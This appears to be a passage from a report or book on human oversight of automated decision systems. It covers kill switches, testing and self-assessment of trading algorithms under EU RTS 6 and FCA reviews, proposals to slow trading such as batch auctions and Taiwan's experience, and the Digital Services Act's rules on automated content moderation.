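Knight's staff lacked guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Article 14 of RTS 6 addresses that problem by requiring a written policy on using the kill switch, arrangements for shutting down algorithms, and staff training. The regulation lets each firm decide how serious a fault must be before the switch is used and which employee may press it.

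### Why a firm may hesitate

A kill switch cancels orders that have not traded, but it can't undo completed trades, so it can leave a firm with a partly hedged position. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of S&P 500 futures and sells matching shares in many small orders, hoping to profit from a small price difference. After it has sold $30 million of the shares, an alert appears and staff cancel the remaining orders. The firm still owns $20 million of futures with nothing to offset them, and it would lose $1 million if the market fell 5% before staff could complete the hedge.

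The employee who stops a healthy system causes a visible loss and may have to explain it. One who waits another minute may find that the alert was false. Whether waiting makes financial sense depends on how likely a fault is. If *C* is the cost of stopping a healthy system, *L* is the loss avoided by stopping a faulty one, and *p* is the probability of a fault, stopping pays when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

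If a needless stop would cost the firm $1 million and stopping a faulty algorithm would save it $4 million, the firm should stop when it thinks the chance of a fault is above 20%. But a faulty algorithm can also hurt other investors by moving prices. If stopping it would save them another $15 million, the right threshold for the market as a whole is 5%. A firm that considers only its own money would keep trading when the chance of a fault was between 5% and 20%.

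Stopping can also do harm, because other investors may need the firm's offers to buy or sell. In the Flash Crash, so many firms withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage any remaining orders and positions. In the example above, staff might cancel the faulty program's orders and use a separate system or another broker to sell the last $20 million of shares.

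A firm can make hesitation less likely by setting its threshold before an emergency. Its policy could let the independent monitor, who has less reason than the trader to protect a profitable strategy, stop an algorithm without the trader's agreement. It could also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm. RTS 6 requires that the monitor can challenge the trader and that monitoring staff start remedial action when necessary, but a monitor who has to persuade a senior trader first may act too late.

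Firms must review and test these arrangements every year. A technical test can confirm that the kill switch cancels orders on every venue. The firm could also run an unannounced drill to find out whether anyone would use it. The person on duty would see a plausible fault, a half-finished hedge and a mounting loss, and would have to decide, without calling a manager, whether to use the switch.

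## Certifying, testing and inspecting trading algorithms

A kill switch helps only once an algorithm has started to go wrong. Tests can find some faults before the algorithm sends its first order, and RTS 6 requires firms to run them. It also makes certain people responsible for the results. A designated person authorises each new algorithm, risk managers assess the firm's algorithms once a year, and senior managers approve the assessment. None of these people decides individual orders. Their authority depends on what they learn from the tests and on whether they can keep a doubtful algorithm out of the market.

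### From the test environment to the live market

The European Commission's regulation requires firms to have a testing method that ensures their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways, follow each venue's rules, don't contribute to disorderly trading and keep working when markets are under stress. Firms must run most of these tests on systems separate from the ones that send live orders.

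A conformance test checks only whether the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems, including whether it reads the exchange's data correctly and interacts with the matching engine as intended. An algorithm with a ruinous strategy could still pass if it sent its orders in the right format.

Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also limit how many different shares the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of venues it uses. The carmaker algorithm might start with two shares on one exchange and a maximum position of €100,000. RTS 6 does not specify how low the first limits should be or how quickly the firm may raise them.

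These limits might have helped Knight Capital more than a review of its code. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change to live systems beforehand, but Knight's error came later, when a technician missed the eighth server during installation. If Knight had launched the new programme in five shares, the erroneous orders would probably have stayed within those five instead of reaching 154.

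Firms must record who made each material change to their trading software, who approved it, when it happened and what it involved. The testing and authorisation duties apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so a program that only picks which shares to buy may not be covered. In *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), a review of several kinds of firm, the FCA praised firms that applied the same controls to such programs.

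The firm must also stress-test its systems once a year. One test uses twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and another uses twice its highest trading volume in that period. ESMA accepts that the volume test is harder because it covers the full cycle from creating an order to processing the completed trade. It expects "a reasonable level of assurance" that the systems would cope.

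Testing at twice the recent peak sets a clear minimum, but that minimum falls after a quiet half-year. Trading volume rose almost tenfold in the Flash Crash, and a test at twice the peak would cover such a jump only if the peak had already been about five times the usual level. The test also checks only whether a system can handle the volume, and a system that can process twice as many messages can still send the wrong orders.

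Firms run simulations to see how an algorithm behaves in a crisis. Some replay past periods of market stress, some invent scenarios and others do both, according to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The other traders in a replay can't react to the new algorithm, and more computing power doesn't remove this limitation. Replaying 6 May 2010 would show how the carmaker algorithm responds to falling prices, but not whether its own selling would have made other programs sell faster.

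### The yearly self-assessment

Each year, the firm's risk managers must write a validation report on its algorithms, chain of responsibility, emergency plans and overall compliance. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies it identifies. A manager who signs this report should have more information than Knight's chief executive, who relied on colleagues' certificates.

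A self-assessment form from the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, lists 19 articles of RTS 6. For each article, the firm grades itself "good", "pass", "insufficient" or "not applicable", and must explain the grade and state whether it needs to take remedial action. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA also expects an article-by-article assessment, with a clear rationale for the firm's view of its overall compliance.

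This format makes it harder to skip a duty, but like Knight's review, it can fail to reveal that a control is missing. A firm could truthfully grade itself "good" on every control it has and still lack one it needs. To find that gap, staff would have to start from a possible failure and work out which control would stop it.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, are supposed to provide some of this challenge. Article 2 of RTS 6 says they must have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. They must be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details, and be able to reach whoever controls the kill switch at any time. Article 3 adds that risk and compliance staff need sufficient knowledge of the trading strategies, and enough authority to challenge traders when an algorithm causes disorder or raises suspicions of market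 abuse.

A general understanding of an algorithm may be enough for a compliance officer to ask why it cancels 95% of its orders, but judging whether the developer's answer is true requires more detailed knowledge. Contact with technical staff helps only partly, because the person best able to explain an algorithm is often the person who built it.

The UK also treats algorithmic trading as a "certification function", which means a firm must certify at least once a year that each person doing this work is fit for the job. According to the 2018 review, the function covers staff who approve an algorithm's release, approve material changes to it or monitor it. The certificate concerns the person's competence and character, so it does not show that any particular algorithm is safe.

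### What the FCA found in 2018 and 2025

The FCA has twice looked at how firms carry out these duties. Its 2018 report drew on reviews it did before MiFID II took effect, covering investment banks, investment managers and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. In 2025 it examined ten principal trading firms. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings to look into particular areas.

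| Subject | 2018 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | All firms had the main types, but some were much cruder than others | All firms had adequate controls, but some had not recorded who was responsible for them |
| Material changes | Firms had difficulty showing what counted as one | Most had a clear definition, but some had not documented it |
| List of algorithms | Some firms could give only generic descriptions | Most lists were complete, but some did not name who could operate each algorithm |
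| Records and self-assessments | Firms often documented decisions poorly | Self-assessments had improved, but some omitted parts of RTS 6 |
| Compliance staff | Knowledge and involvement varied considerably | Some still knew too little to challenge traders effectively |

The FCA judged that there had been an improvement, but the two groups of firms were too different to compare directly. It also wrote of "some", "many" and "most" firms without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether a weakness affected two of the ten firms or five.

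Some firms had not addressed the training of compliance staff or the outsourcing of technology at all, even though the self-assessment is supposed to catch such omissions. Senior managers had to approve these reports, and either did not notice the missing parts or did not insist on them. At some firms the board received no information about the release of new algorithms.

The 2018 review found that compliance staff could lack authority for different reasons. At most small specialist firms, they took part throughout an algorithm's development but did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms, they were not always fully involved. By 2025, some firms had compliance officers with strong technical knowledge who questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market.

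Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not have a good technical understanding of how the software had been developed. RTS 6 lets a firm use a supplier's test environment but leaves the firm fully responsible for the testing, so a firm can be responsible for tests that its own staff did not run and may not be able to judge. ESMA's briefing adds that a firm must be able to suspend a bought-in algorithm without the supplier's consent. If a firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, it may rely on a contract in which the supplier promises to meet it.

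The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and asked two of them for attestations, which are formal statements by a senior person that the firm has taken or will take a particular action, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA had made no further data requests when it issued that reply, a few weeks after publishing the review. That is too soon to judge the follow-up, but an attestation is another signed document, and it adds to the regulator's knowledge only if someone checks it.

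### Models that change after the test

Firms must retest an algorithm when they substantially update it. That works well for software whose rules stay the same until a programmer rewrites them. A machine-learning program instead finds patterns in data, and the firm may retrain it every week or every night to keep up with the market. Azzutti (2026), in *AI Governance after MiFID II*, argues that RTS 6 presupposes fixed rules that a firm can validate in advance. Small changes to a learning system may not qualify as substantial updates even though they alter how it trades.

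Suppose a firm treats any change of more than 10% in an algorithm's average order size as material. It retrains the model weekly, and the average order grows by 2% each time. No single change comes near the threshold, but after 50 weeks the average order is about 2.7 times as large as it was when the firm tested the algorithm (1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.69).

The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested rather than the previous week's. The total change would then pass 10% at the fifth retraining. The firm would also need to compare other behaviour, such as how often the model cancels orders or how quickly it sells when prices fall, because a model can change in one respect but not in another.

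In February 2026, ESMA told firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It defined a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules, and said firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining machine-learning components. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* advises clients that several minor updates may together trigger the testing requirements.

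The briefing gives no method for measuring accumulated change and leaves some uncertainty about how often to test. Almost any retraining "may" alter behaviour, so on a literal reading a firm that retrains every night would need about 250 approvals a year, one for each trading day. The person giving those approvals could easily end up approving everything, like the trader who accepts every order. But ESMA describes retesting after retraining only as good practice to consider, which suggests it does not expect a full set of tests each time. A workable compromise would be to compare each retrained version automatically with the last tested one and have a person review it when the difference grows too large.

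Even a model that nobody retrains can become unsafe if the market changes. A strategy tested when shares were easy to sell may push prices down sharply once buyers become scarce. Because the firm has not changed the software, its change procedure will not trigger a review. The yearly assessment might find the problem, but up to twelve months after it arises.

Pre-trade controls provide some protection because they don't depend on understanding the model. A cap on order value stops an oversized order whether it came from a programmer's error or a year of retraining. ESMA tells firms to take the risks of AI-generated trading signals into account when designing these controls. Azzutti raises the possibility that a model could learn to manipulate prices with many small orders. A cap does less to prevent this, since each order may look normal.

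ESMA also infers from the "general understanding" requirement that algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This may be hard. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) introduces a book by the sociologist Christian Borch about trading systems that are becoming more opaque even to their designers. If a model's builders can't say why it sold, a compliance officer can't learn the reason from them. The officer can still study what the model does in tests, which may be enough for many decisions about its limits.

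### What the public authority can see

Most of this evidence stays inside the firm. In the EU, a firm must notify its national authority that it trades by algorithm, and the authority can ask for details of its strategies, limits and tests. The FCA can require a firm to describe its strategies within 14 days. High-frequency traders must also keep chronological records of their orders, which a supervisor can use to reconstruct what happened. Azzutti doubts that the descriptions reveal much about the most complex systems, because even the developers may not understand a system's strategy.

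In the United States, the CFTC tried to go further with its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required many firms that trade futures by algorithm to register, test their systems and keep a repository of their source code. The first version, published in 2015, would have let CFTC and Department of Justice officials inspect that code without a subpoena, as they could a firm's ordinary business records.

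Trading firms objected strongly because source code can contain their most valuable trade secrets, and a competitor who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. They feared leaks and theft from government computers. They also pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which the recipient can challenge. But investigators need to know what an algorithm was doing before a disruption, and a firm that has not kept old versions of its code can't produce them even under a valid subpoena.

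A revised proposal in 2016 would have let the CFTC obtain code through a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of its commissioners. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, opposed this version too, because the special request would still have bypassed the subpoena process. The CFTC withdrew the proposed regulation in June 2020.

The principles that replaced it, adopted in December 2020, apply to futures exchanges instead of trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade risk controls and promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. The principles do not require a source code repository or impose testing duties as detailed as those in RTS 6. The CFTC thus left exchanges to decide much of what traders must do, while it continued to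 supervise the exchanges.

Officials may have been able to learn less from code than the dispute suggested. An inspector who read Knight's new program in July 2012 could not have learned from it that a technician would fail to install it on one server. The code would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators wanted to know why the old function did not stop. In a machine learning system, the source code mainly describes how the system learns. To reproduce its decisions, an investigator would also need the trained model and the data it received that day.

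Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 requires exchanges to make their members mark orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm used. This requirement took effect in April 2014, and MiFID II later introduced a similar one for trading venues across the EU.

Labels let a supervisor narrow an investigation quickly. If a firm sent 40,000 orders during a sudden price fall and 38,000 of them carried the same label, the supervisor would know which algorithm to ask about. The label wouldn't show why the algorithm sent them, but it wouldn't reveal trade secrets either.

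The usefulness of a label depends on what the firm counts as one algorithm. The supervisor learns little if a firm gives all its programs one label. If the firm creates a new label after every retraining, each one will have too short a history to show a pattern. ESMA found the same difficulty with trading strategies, since some firms may group many different activities as one strategy while others may claim thousands. In 2026 ESMA defined a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour, which should make firms' answers more consistent.

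### Whether the paperwork changes practice

A sceptic could see much of this system as paperwork, in which firms assess themselves, managers sign the results and regulators read a sample years later. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) gives this view some support. Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly with people at specialist algorithmic trading firms. Min and Borch thought a firm could conceivably comply formally with MiFID II without making markets much more stable.

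They based this on how much freedom the law leaves to firms, not on a count of firms that complied only on paper. The passages they quote come from the directive, which calls for "appropriate" testing and "suitable" controls. RTS 6 is more specific about who must approve an algorithm and how large a stress test must be, though it still lets firms choose the scenarios and limits.

The same interviews suggest that firms did take basic precautions. They routinely tested strategies on past data, increased the size of their trading gradually and had kill switches. The law may not deserve the credit, because the owners of many small trading firms risk their own money and so have a strong reason to test even if no regulator requires it.

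Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that has relied entirely on machine learning for its trading strategies since 2014. They interviewed 18 people there, observed meetings and read internal documents, including incident reports. Staff had procedures to keep bad data from distorting what the system learned and to stop the system from manipulating the market, but incidents still occurred. Min and Borch thought the firm had probably gone further than most in looking for small failures and learning from them, so the study is better evidence of what firms can do than of what they usually do.

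Paperwork such as an incident report can change the next version of a system if staff have to act on it. The FCA's 2025 review has some evidence of this. When firms had outside auditors review their self-assessments, the auditors often recommended improvements, and the firms tracked the resulting actions. Some firms also checked whether staff had wrongly classed a material change as minor. These examples suggest that preparing the documents can change practice, though the FCA did not report how often it led a firm to alter or delay an algorithm.

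The person who authorises new algorithms is better placed than a trader facing a pop-up warning, because they have days or weeks to decide, can see test results and have the formal power to refuse. The main uncertainty is how well they understand the system. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* draws on 213 interviews to examine the problems that arise when people delegate trading decisions and know less than the person or system making them. Managers who approve a model on its developers' word are in that position.

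A firm could find out whether its approvals matter by counting how many algorithms the designated person rejects or sends back, and recording what the developers then change. A count of zero would be inconclusive, because the algorithms might all be sound or the designated person might approve everything. The firm could therefore also submit an algorithm with a deliberate flaw and see whether anyone stops it before release.

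Such a yearly test would cover only the firm's own system, so every firm that automatically paused trading in the Flash Crash could have passed it. Min and Borch argue that precautions that make sense for one firm can make the whole market less stable, as those pauses did.

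## Proposals to slow trading to a human pace

Limits, tests and kill switches leave trading at machine speed. Some politicians and economists wanted to slow trading down, so that a lead of a few millionths of a second would matter less. They proposed a minimum life for every order, auctions at fixed intervals in place of continuous trading, short delays at exchanges, and fees or taxes on cancelled orders. Several could slow the race between machines but would still leave far too little time for a person to react.

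### The European Parliament's half-second rule

A high-frequency trader may cancel an order within milliseconds because a related price has moved. A minimum resting time forbids this. During the MiFID II negotiations, the European Parliament adopted a text requiring exchanges to keep every order valid for at least 500 milliseconds, during which traders could not cancel or change it. The Council of the European Union circulated the text in October 2012.

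Parliament's economic committee had approved the package by 45 votes to 0 that September. Flanagan (2012), in *What's In and What's Out in MiFID II*, called the half-second minimum its most controversial addition. The full Parliament backed the package by 495 votes to 15, with 19 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments. Recast* (2012). Members were voting on many changes at once, so the count doesn't show how many wanted the half-second minimum.

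The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) summarises the debate, in which Markus Ferber, who steered the law through Parliament, called high-frequency trading very dangerous and open to manipulation. Werner Langen wanted speed limits to stop powerful computers from manipulating the market, and Robert Goebbels wanted to help long-term investors. The supporters were trying to curb high-frequency traders, and the summary does not record any of them asking for time for human judgement.

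Negotiators rejected the rule during talks with national governments, according to Agence Europe's *MiFID II adjustments to financial instrument markets enshrined*. FIA (2014), the futures industry's trade association, noted that the agreed texts required algorithm testing and trading halts but no minimum resting time. The law that Parliament approved in April 2014 kept a weaker version of the idea by allowing exchanges to vary their fees for cancelled orders according to how long each order stood, as the European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments. Recast* (2014) explains.

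Experts had advised against the rule. Foresight, a two-year study for the UK government, was "doubtful that minimum resting times would be a step in the right direction", Markets Media reported. One objection is that the rule would widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose a firm offers 10,000 shares at £10.00, and 100 milliseconds later news raises their value to £10.05. Under the rule the firm cannot withdraw the offer for another 400 milliseconds, so someone buys the shares at £10.00 and the firm loses £500. If this happened to one offer in 50, the firm would lose an average of £10 an offer, or 0.1p a share, and would have to raise its price by at least that much to cover the loss.

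The rule would have slowed only the firm making the offer, so a computer could still have bought the shares the moment the news came out. A person who reacted in a fifth of a second would have seen the £10.00 offer but probably been too late to buy at that price.

### Two traders, one millisecond apart

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. All trading would take place in auctions like the one that reopens a share after a halt, held at short, fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. If there aren't enough shares for everyone willing to pay the auction price, the exchange can divide them in proportion to the size of the orders, so arriving early in the interval brings no advantage.

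Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares at €10.00 and news raises their value to €10.05. Trader A's order to buy all of them reaches the exchange one millisecond before trader B's. In continuous trading, A gets all 1,000 shares and a gain of €50, and B gets nothing.

Now suppose the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. The two orders land in different auctions only if an auction falls in the one millisecond between them. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, gives the chance that they land in the same auction as (*L* − *d*) / *L*, where *L* is the time between auctions and *d* is the slower trader's delay. Here that is (100 − 1) / 100, or 99%. A and B then have to compete on price. If each will pay up to €10.05, demand exceeds supply at any lower price, so the shares sell at €10.05 and neither trader profits from the news.

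The firm that made the offer gains too, because it usually has time to withdraw or reprice it before the auction. In continuous trading, the firm is at a disadvantage even if everyone is equally fast. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) explains that if ten equally fast traders react to the same news, and the firm tries to withdraw its offer while the other nine try to take it, the firm has a 90% chance of being too late.

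The auctions run about every tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part. Someone who needs a fifth of a second to press a button already on the screen would miss both the auction in progress and the next one, and someone who reads the news for ten seconds would miss about 100. To include people, the interval between auctions would have to be at least as long as the time they need to read and respond.

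| Time between auctions | Trader one millisecond behind | Person who reacts in 0.2 seconds | Person who thinks for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 99.98% | 96% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | Almost 100% | 99.98% | 95% |

*Chance of reaching the same auction as the fastest trader.*

If auctions were held every 20 minutes, a US trading day of six and a half hours would have room for 19. People would have time to consider an order before each auction, but nothing would require them to. A fund could still let an algorithm choose the price and quantity, and a faulty program like Knight's could still put thousands of orders into a single auction.

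Short auctions could help people indirectly, by making it less likely that safety checks cause a firm to lose trades. In continuous trading, a firm that adds a check lasting 10 millionths of a second may lose many races to trade first, since races in London are usually won by about that margin. With an auction every tenth of a second, the same check would make the firm miss only one auction in 10,000. The risk managers who set automatic limits would then face less pressure to keep the checks few and simple.

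### What Taiwan measured

The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in auctions about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. This was the reverse of the change Budish and his co-authors had proposed, and it allowed researchers to measure the effects.

Indriawan and colleagues studied the exchange's 100 largest companies and matched each with a similar one in South Korea, to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. Their main comparison left out February to April 2020. They found that trading firms' losses from trades made just before prices moved against them rose by 36%. The firms' other costs and profits fell by 11%, which partly offset this increase, so the overall cost of an immediate trade rose by about 5%. This cost rose for the most traded shares, but the two effects cancelled out for the least traded ones.

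The difference was minor for a small investor. Buying and later selling NT$100,000 of an average share in the sample would have cost about NT$224 in spread under the auctions, and the switch added roughly NT$11. Taiwan's tax on the sale was NT$300.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, prices became steadier and investors saved at least NT$550 million a year. Citadel Securities has an interest in the result because it is a large market maker, a firm that earns money by continuously offering to buy and sell. The paper also estimated the spread indirectly, from how much prices moved over two minutes, and compared Taiwan with Hong Kong over full years that included the worst weeks of the pandemic.

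Citadel Securities miscalculated the extra increase in Taiwan's trading as 15% by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise from Taiwan's 95% rise. The difference is 15 percentage points, but Taiwan's trading ended up only about 8% higher than if it had grown at Hong Kong's rate (1.95 / 1.80 ≈ 1.08).

The academic study is the better guide to trading costs because it measured them more directly and compared individual companies. It doesn't, however, show that slower is always better. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the Taiwanese market improved from 2010 to 2014 as the exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Five-second auctions may therefore have been cheaper than both slower auctions and continuous trading, at least for the busiest shares. If so, auctions slow enough for a person to think would probably raise costs.

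### Why exchanges kept continuous trading

Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Indriawan and his co-authors suggest this is because exchanges earn more when more shares change hands, and volume rose after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. Some of the extra trades probably came from the speed race. An exchange can therefore lose income by adopting a design that is cheaper for investors.

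An exchange that slows down alone may also lose customers. If it holds auctions while its rivals trade continuously, a trader who wants to act on news at once can go to a rival. Taiwan avoided this problem because its trading was concentrated on one exchange. In the 2012 debate, the British member Roger Helmer argued more broadly against the whole MiFID II package, saying that trade would move to wherever it was most free.

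Auctions have become an option alongside continuous trading rather than a replacement for it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes several European venues that offer both. In the United States, the exchange operator Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there. Investors who dislike the race for speed can use the auctions, but the race persists in continuous trading.

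The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This helps investors who let IEX set their order's price by reference to the wider market, because the exchange can update that price before a faster trader's order gets through. It doesn't help trader B, because A's order waits just as long and still arrives a millisecond earlier. The delay is too short for a person to react, which takes more than 500 times as long.

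Slower trading might hurt small investors if it reversed the fall in costs that Angel and his co-authors credited largely to automation. The UK government's *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets* also stressed the gains. But most of those gains came from replacing telephone calls and floor brokers with computers, and a market with an auction every tenth of a second would still be fully electronic. The possible loss of these gains is therefore a much stronger argument against returning to manual trading than against slowing computers by a fraction of a second.

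### Charging for cancelled orders

Fees and taxes let traders cancel orders but make frequent cancelling expensive. Parliament's 2012 text would have required exchanges to charge more for a cancelled order than for a completed one, and to charge high-frequency traders extra. The final law made higher fees for cancelled orders optional but kept a limit on the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, with each exchange setting its own maximum. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), the ratio is the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one, so a trader who sends 1,000 orders and completes 10 trades has a ratio of 99.

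Germany's 2013 law, which also introduced labels for algorithms, requires exchanges to charge for excessive use of their systems and to limit how many orders traders send for each trade. In the same year, Italy introduced a 0.02% tax on the value of orders that high-frequency traders changed or cancelled within half a second. The tax applied only to changes and cancellations beyond 60% of the day's orders. A firm that sent 10,000 orders of €5,000 each in a day and cancelled 9,000 within half a second would pay tax on 3,000 of them, at €1 each, for a total of €3,000.

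The firm could avoid the tax by sending fewer orders or by waiting slightly longer than half a second before cancelling. It would not need a person to make these decisions during trading, because a programmer could include the tax in the algorithm's cost calculations. A charge like this may reduce the number of messages an exchange has to process. It can also discourage a firm from updating prices when the market moves, which exposes the firm to the same losses as a minimum resting time. Foresight also worried about limits on orders per trade, according to Markets Media.

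### Whether people could trade by hand again

If the computers failed, or a regulator ordered firms to switch them off, people would have to handle far more trades than they once did. By 2009 there were about 22 million trades a day in NYSE-listed shares. At ten seconds per trade, handling them would take about 9,400 clerks working without a break. Manual traders would not split orders so finely, though. At the average trade size of 2005, trading the same number of shares would take about 3,500 clerks, and fewer still if large investors dealt in bigger blocks.

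Firms that went back to trading by hand during the Flash Crash could follow only some of their usual shares. They might have managed more if the whole market had slowed down, because machines elsewhere were still moving prices. The remaining NYSE floor traders still have the relevant skills, but they work alongside an electronic market, so their example doesn't show that a trading floor could replace it.

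EU rules focus mainly on restoring the software. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires trading firms to prepare for the loss of systems, staff or data and, where appropriate, to be able to run their trading system from a back-up site. MiFID II, formally *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), requires exchanges to be able to keep their services going if their trading systems fail. A firm can meet these duties with a second set of computers. RTS 6 also requires firms to manage the orders and positions left after a shutdown, but that is a much smaller task than carrying on normal business by hand.

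People could most easily take back large, infrequent decisions, such as the fund company's sale of 75,000 futures contracts in the Flash Crash. A broker could agree a price for such a block by telephone in minutes or hours, with time to ask why the client was selling. It would be much harder for people to take over the constant updating of prices for thousands of shares, because each price depends on many others that keep changing.

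A firm could measure how much its staff can do without algorithms by running a drill like the one in the EDPS checklist. It might give traders a simulated market in 20 stocks for an hour and record how many each trader could keep correctly priced. If each managed five and the firm normally dealt in 2,000, it would need 400 traders to cover them all by hand.

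## What the Digital Services Act asks of automated moderation

The DSA lets platforms use software to find, judge and remove a post before any person has seen it, provided that they tell the user why and report publicly on how they moderate. The duties depend on the type and size of the service. Articles 14 and 15 apply to most online intermediaries, Articles 16 and 17 to services that host users' content, and Articles 34, 35, 37 and 42 only to very large platforms and search engines.

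### Eight articles and the people they involve

| Article | What the service must do | Role for people | Whose authority it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation tools in its terms, including algorithmic decision-making and human review | Staff write the terms | The platform's own; users gain information |
| 15 | Report on its use of automation, with indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate | Staff measure errors | Regulators and the public gain information |
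| 16 | Let anyone report illegal content, decide on the report and disclose any automation used | A user or specialist body reports a post | The person reporting can demand a decision, but the platform makes it |
| 17 | Give the affected user reasons, and say whether it used automation | The user reads them and may appeal | The user's |
| 34 | Assess the serious risks its service creates at least once a year | Risk staff study the system as a whole | Managers' and the European Commission's |
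| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Managers choose the measures | The Commission's, since it can find them inadequate |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Outside auditors check compliance | Regulators and the public gain information |
| 42 | Publish the number of moderators for each EU language, their qualifications, and accuracy by language | Staff count moderators and errors | Regulators and the public gain information |

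Six of these articles mainly require a platform to describe, measure or explain what it does. The other two require it to act, by handling reports of illegal content promptly, carefully and objectively (Article 16) and by reducing the risks it has found (Article 35).

The law can set higher standards for people who report posts than for those who delete them. The German group HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, became a "trusted flagger" in June 2025, so platforms must give its reports priority. According to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), the German regulator required each report to be made or approved by someone who had passed at least the first state law exam. Platform moderators, who can remove the post, need no legal training.

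### Whether any article puts a person first

None of these articles requires a person to make the first decision on a post. Articles 16 and 17 require platforms to disclose their use of automation, which implies that software may make that decision. Article 20 prohibits decisions by software alone, but only on complaints, which come after the platform has acted.

Two duties could still lead a platform to involve people earlier. The first is to handle reports carefully, which a platform may be unable to do without a human reader if its classifier can't understand a regional dialect. The second, under Article 35, gives the European Commission a more direct way to press for human reviewers. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the Commission said that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements.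 Its six possible remedies included adequate training and resources for human reviewers. That would put more people to work on a type of content, but it would not guarantee that a person judges any particular advertisement.

Some platforms use human reviewers where the law doesn't require it. Snapchat says its staff review every report from a trusted flagger without automated means, as Trujillo and colleagues note. This is feasible because the volume is small. Snapchat reported only 407 actions on such reports in the second half of 2025, compared with almost 20 million taken on its own initiative under its terms.

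Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), describe the usual arrangement differently in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. They write that software decides essentially every eligible item within a given area of moderation unless the law requires human review. People used to decide cases and now measure how well the software decides them. Their authority has been relocated, in the sense used earlier, and its value depends on whether anyone changes the software when the results are poor.

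### Whose rules the software enforces

In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The remaining 1% removed content that someone had reported as illegal under EU or national law. The share was even smaller on Facebook, where about 186,000 of 184 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, or one in 1,000, followed a report under Article 16.

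The 99% figure is based on the reasons platforms give, and a post such as a death threat can break both the law and a platform's rules. LinkedIn and Pinterest told readers of their reports that they record such cases under their terms, and TikTok and Snapchat said that all the actions they take on their own initiative are based on their terms. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Snapchat systematically used the database field for content that breaks both, in 28.9% of cases. The true share of decisions about illegal content is therefore probably higher than 1%, but the data can't show how much higher.

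Users' rights depend on whether they report content as illegal or as a breach of the platform's terms. HateAid points out that reporting a breach of terms doesn't trigger the duties in Article 16, such as confirming receipt and disclosing any use of automation. On Facebook, reporting a threat as illegal took at least 15 clicks, while reporting it as a breach of terms took five. A user who chose the shorter route could lose those rights without knowing it.

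Private rules can also change faster than law. In January 2025 Meta changed its guidelines to allow some politically or religiously motivated content it had previously banned. Facebook removed 65% of the illegal posts that HateAid flagged with a simple report in 2024, but only 41% in 2025. The new guidelines should not have affected illegal posts. The reported posts were not a representative sample, so the fall may partly reflect different cases in the two years. But HateAid also found similar insults that Facebook removed in 2024 and left up in 2025.

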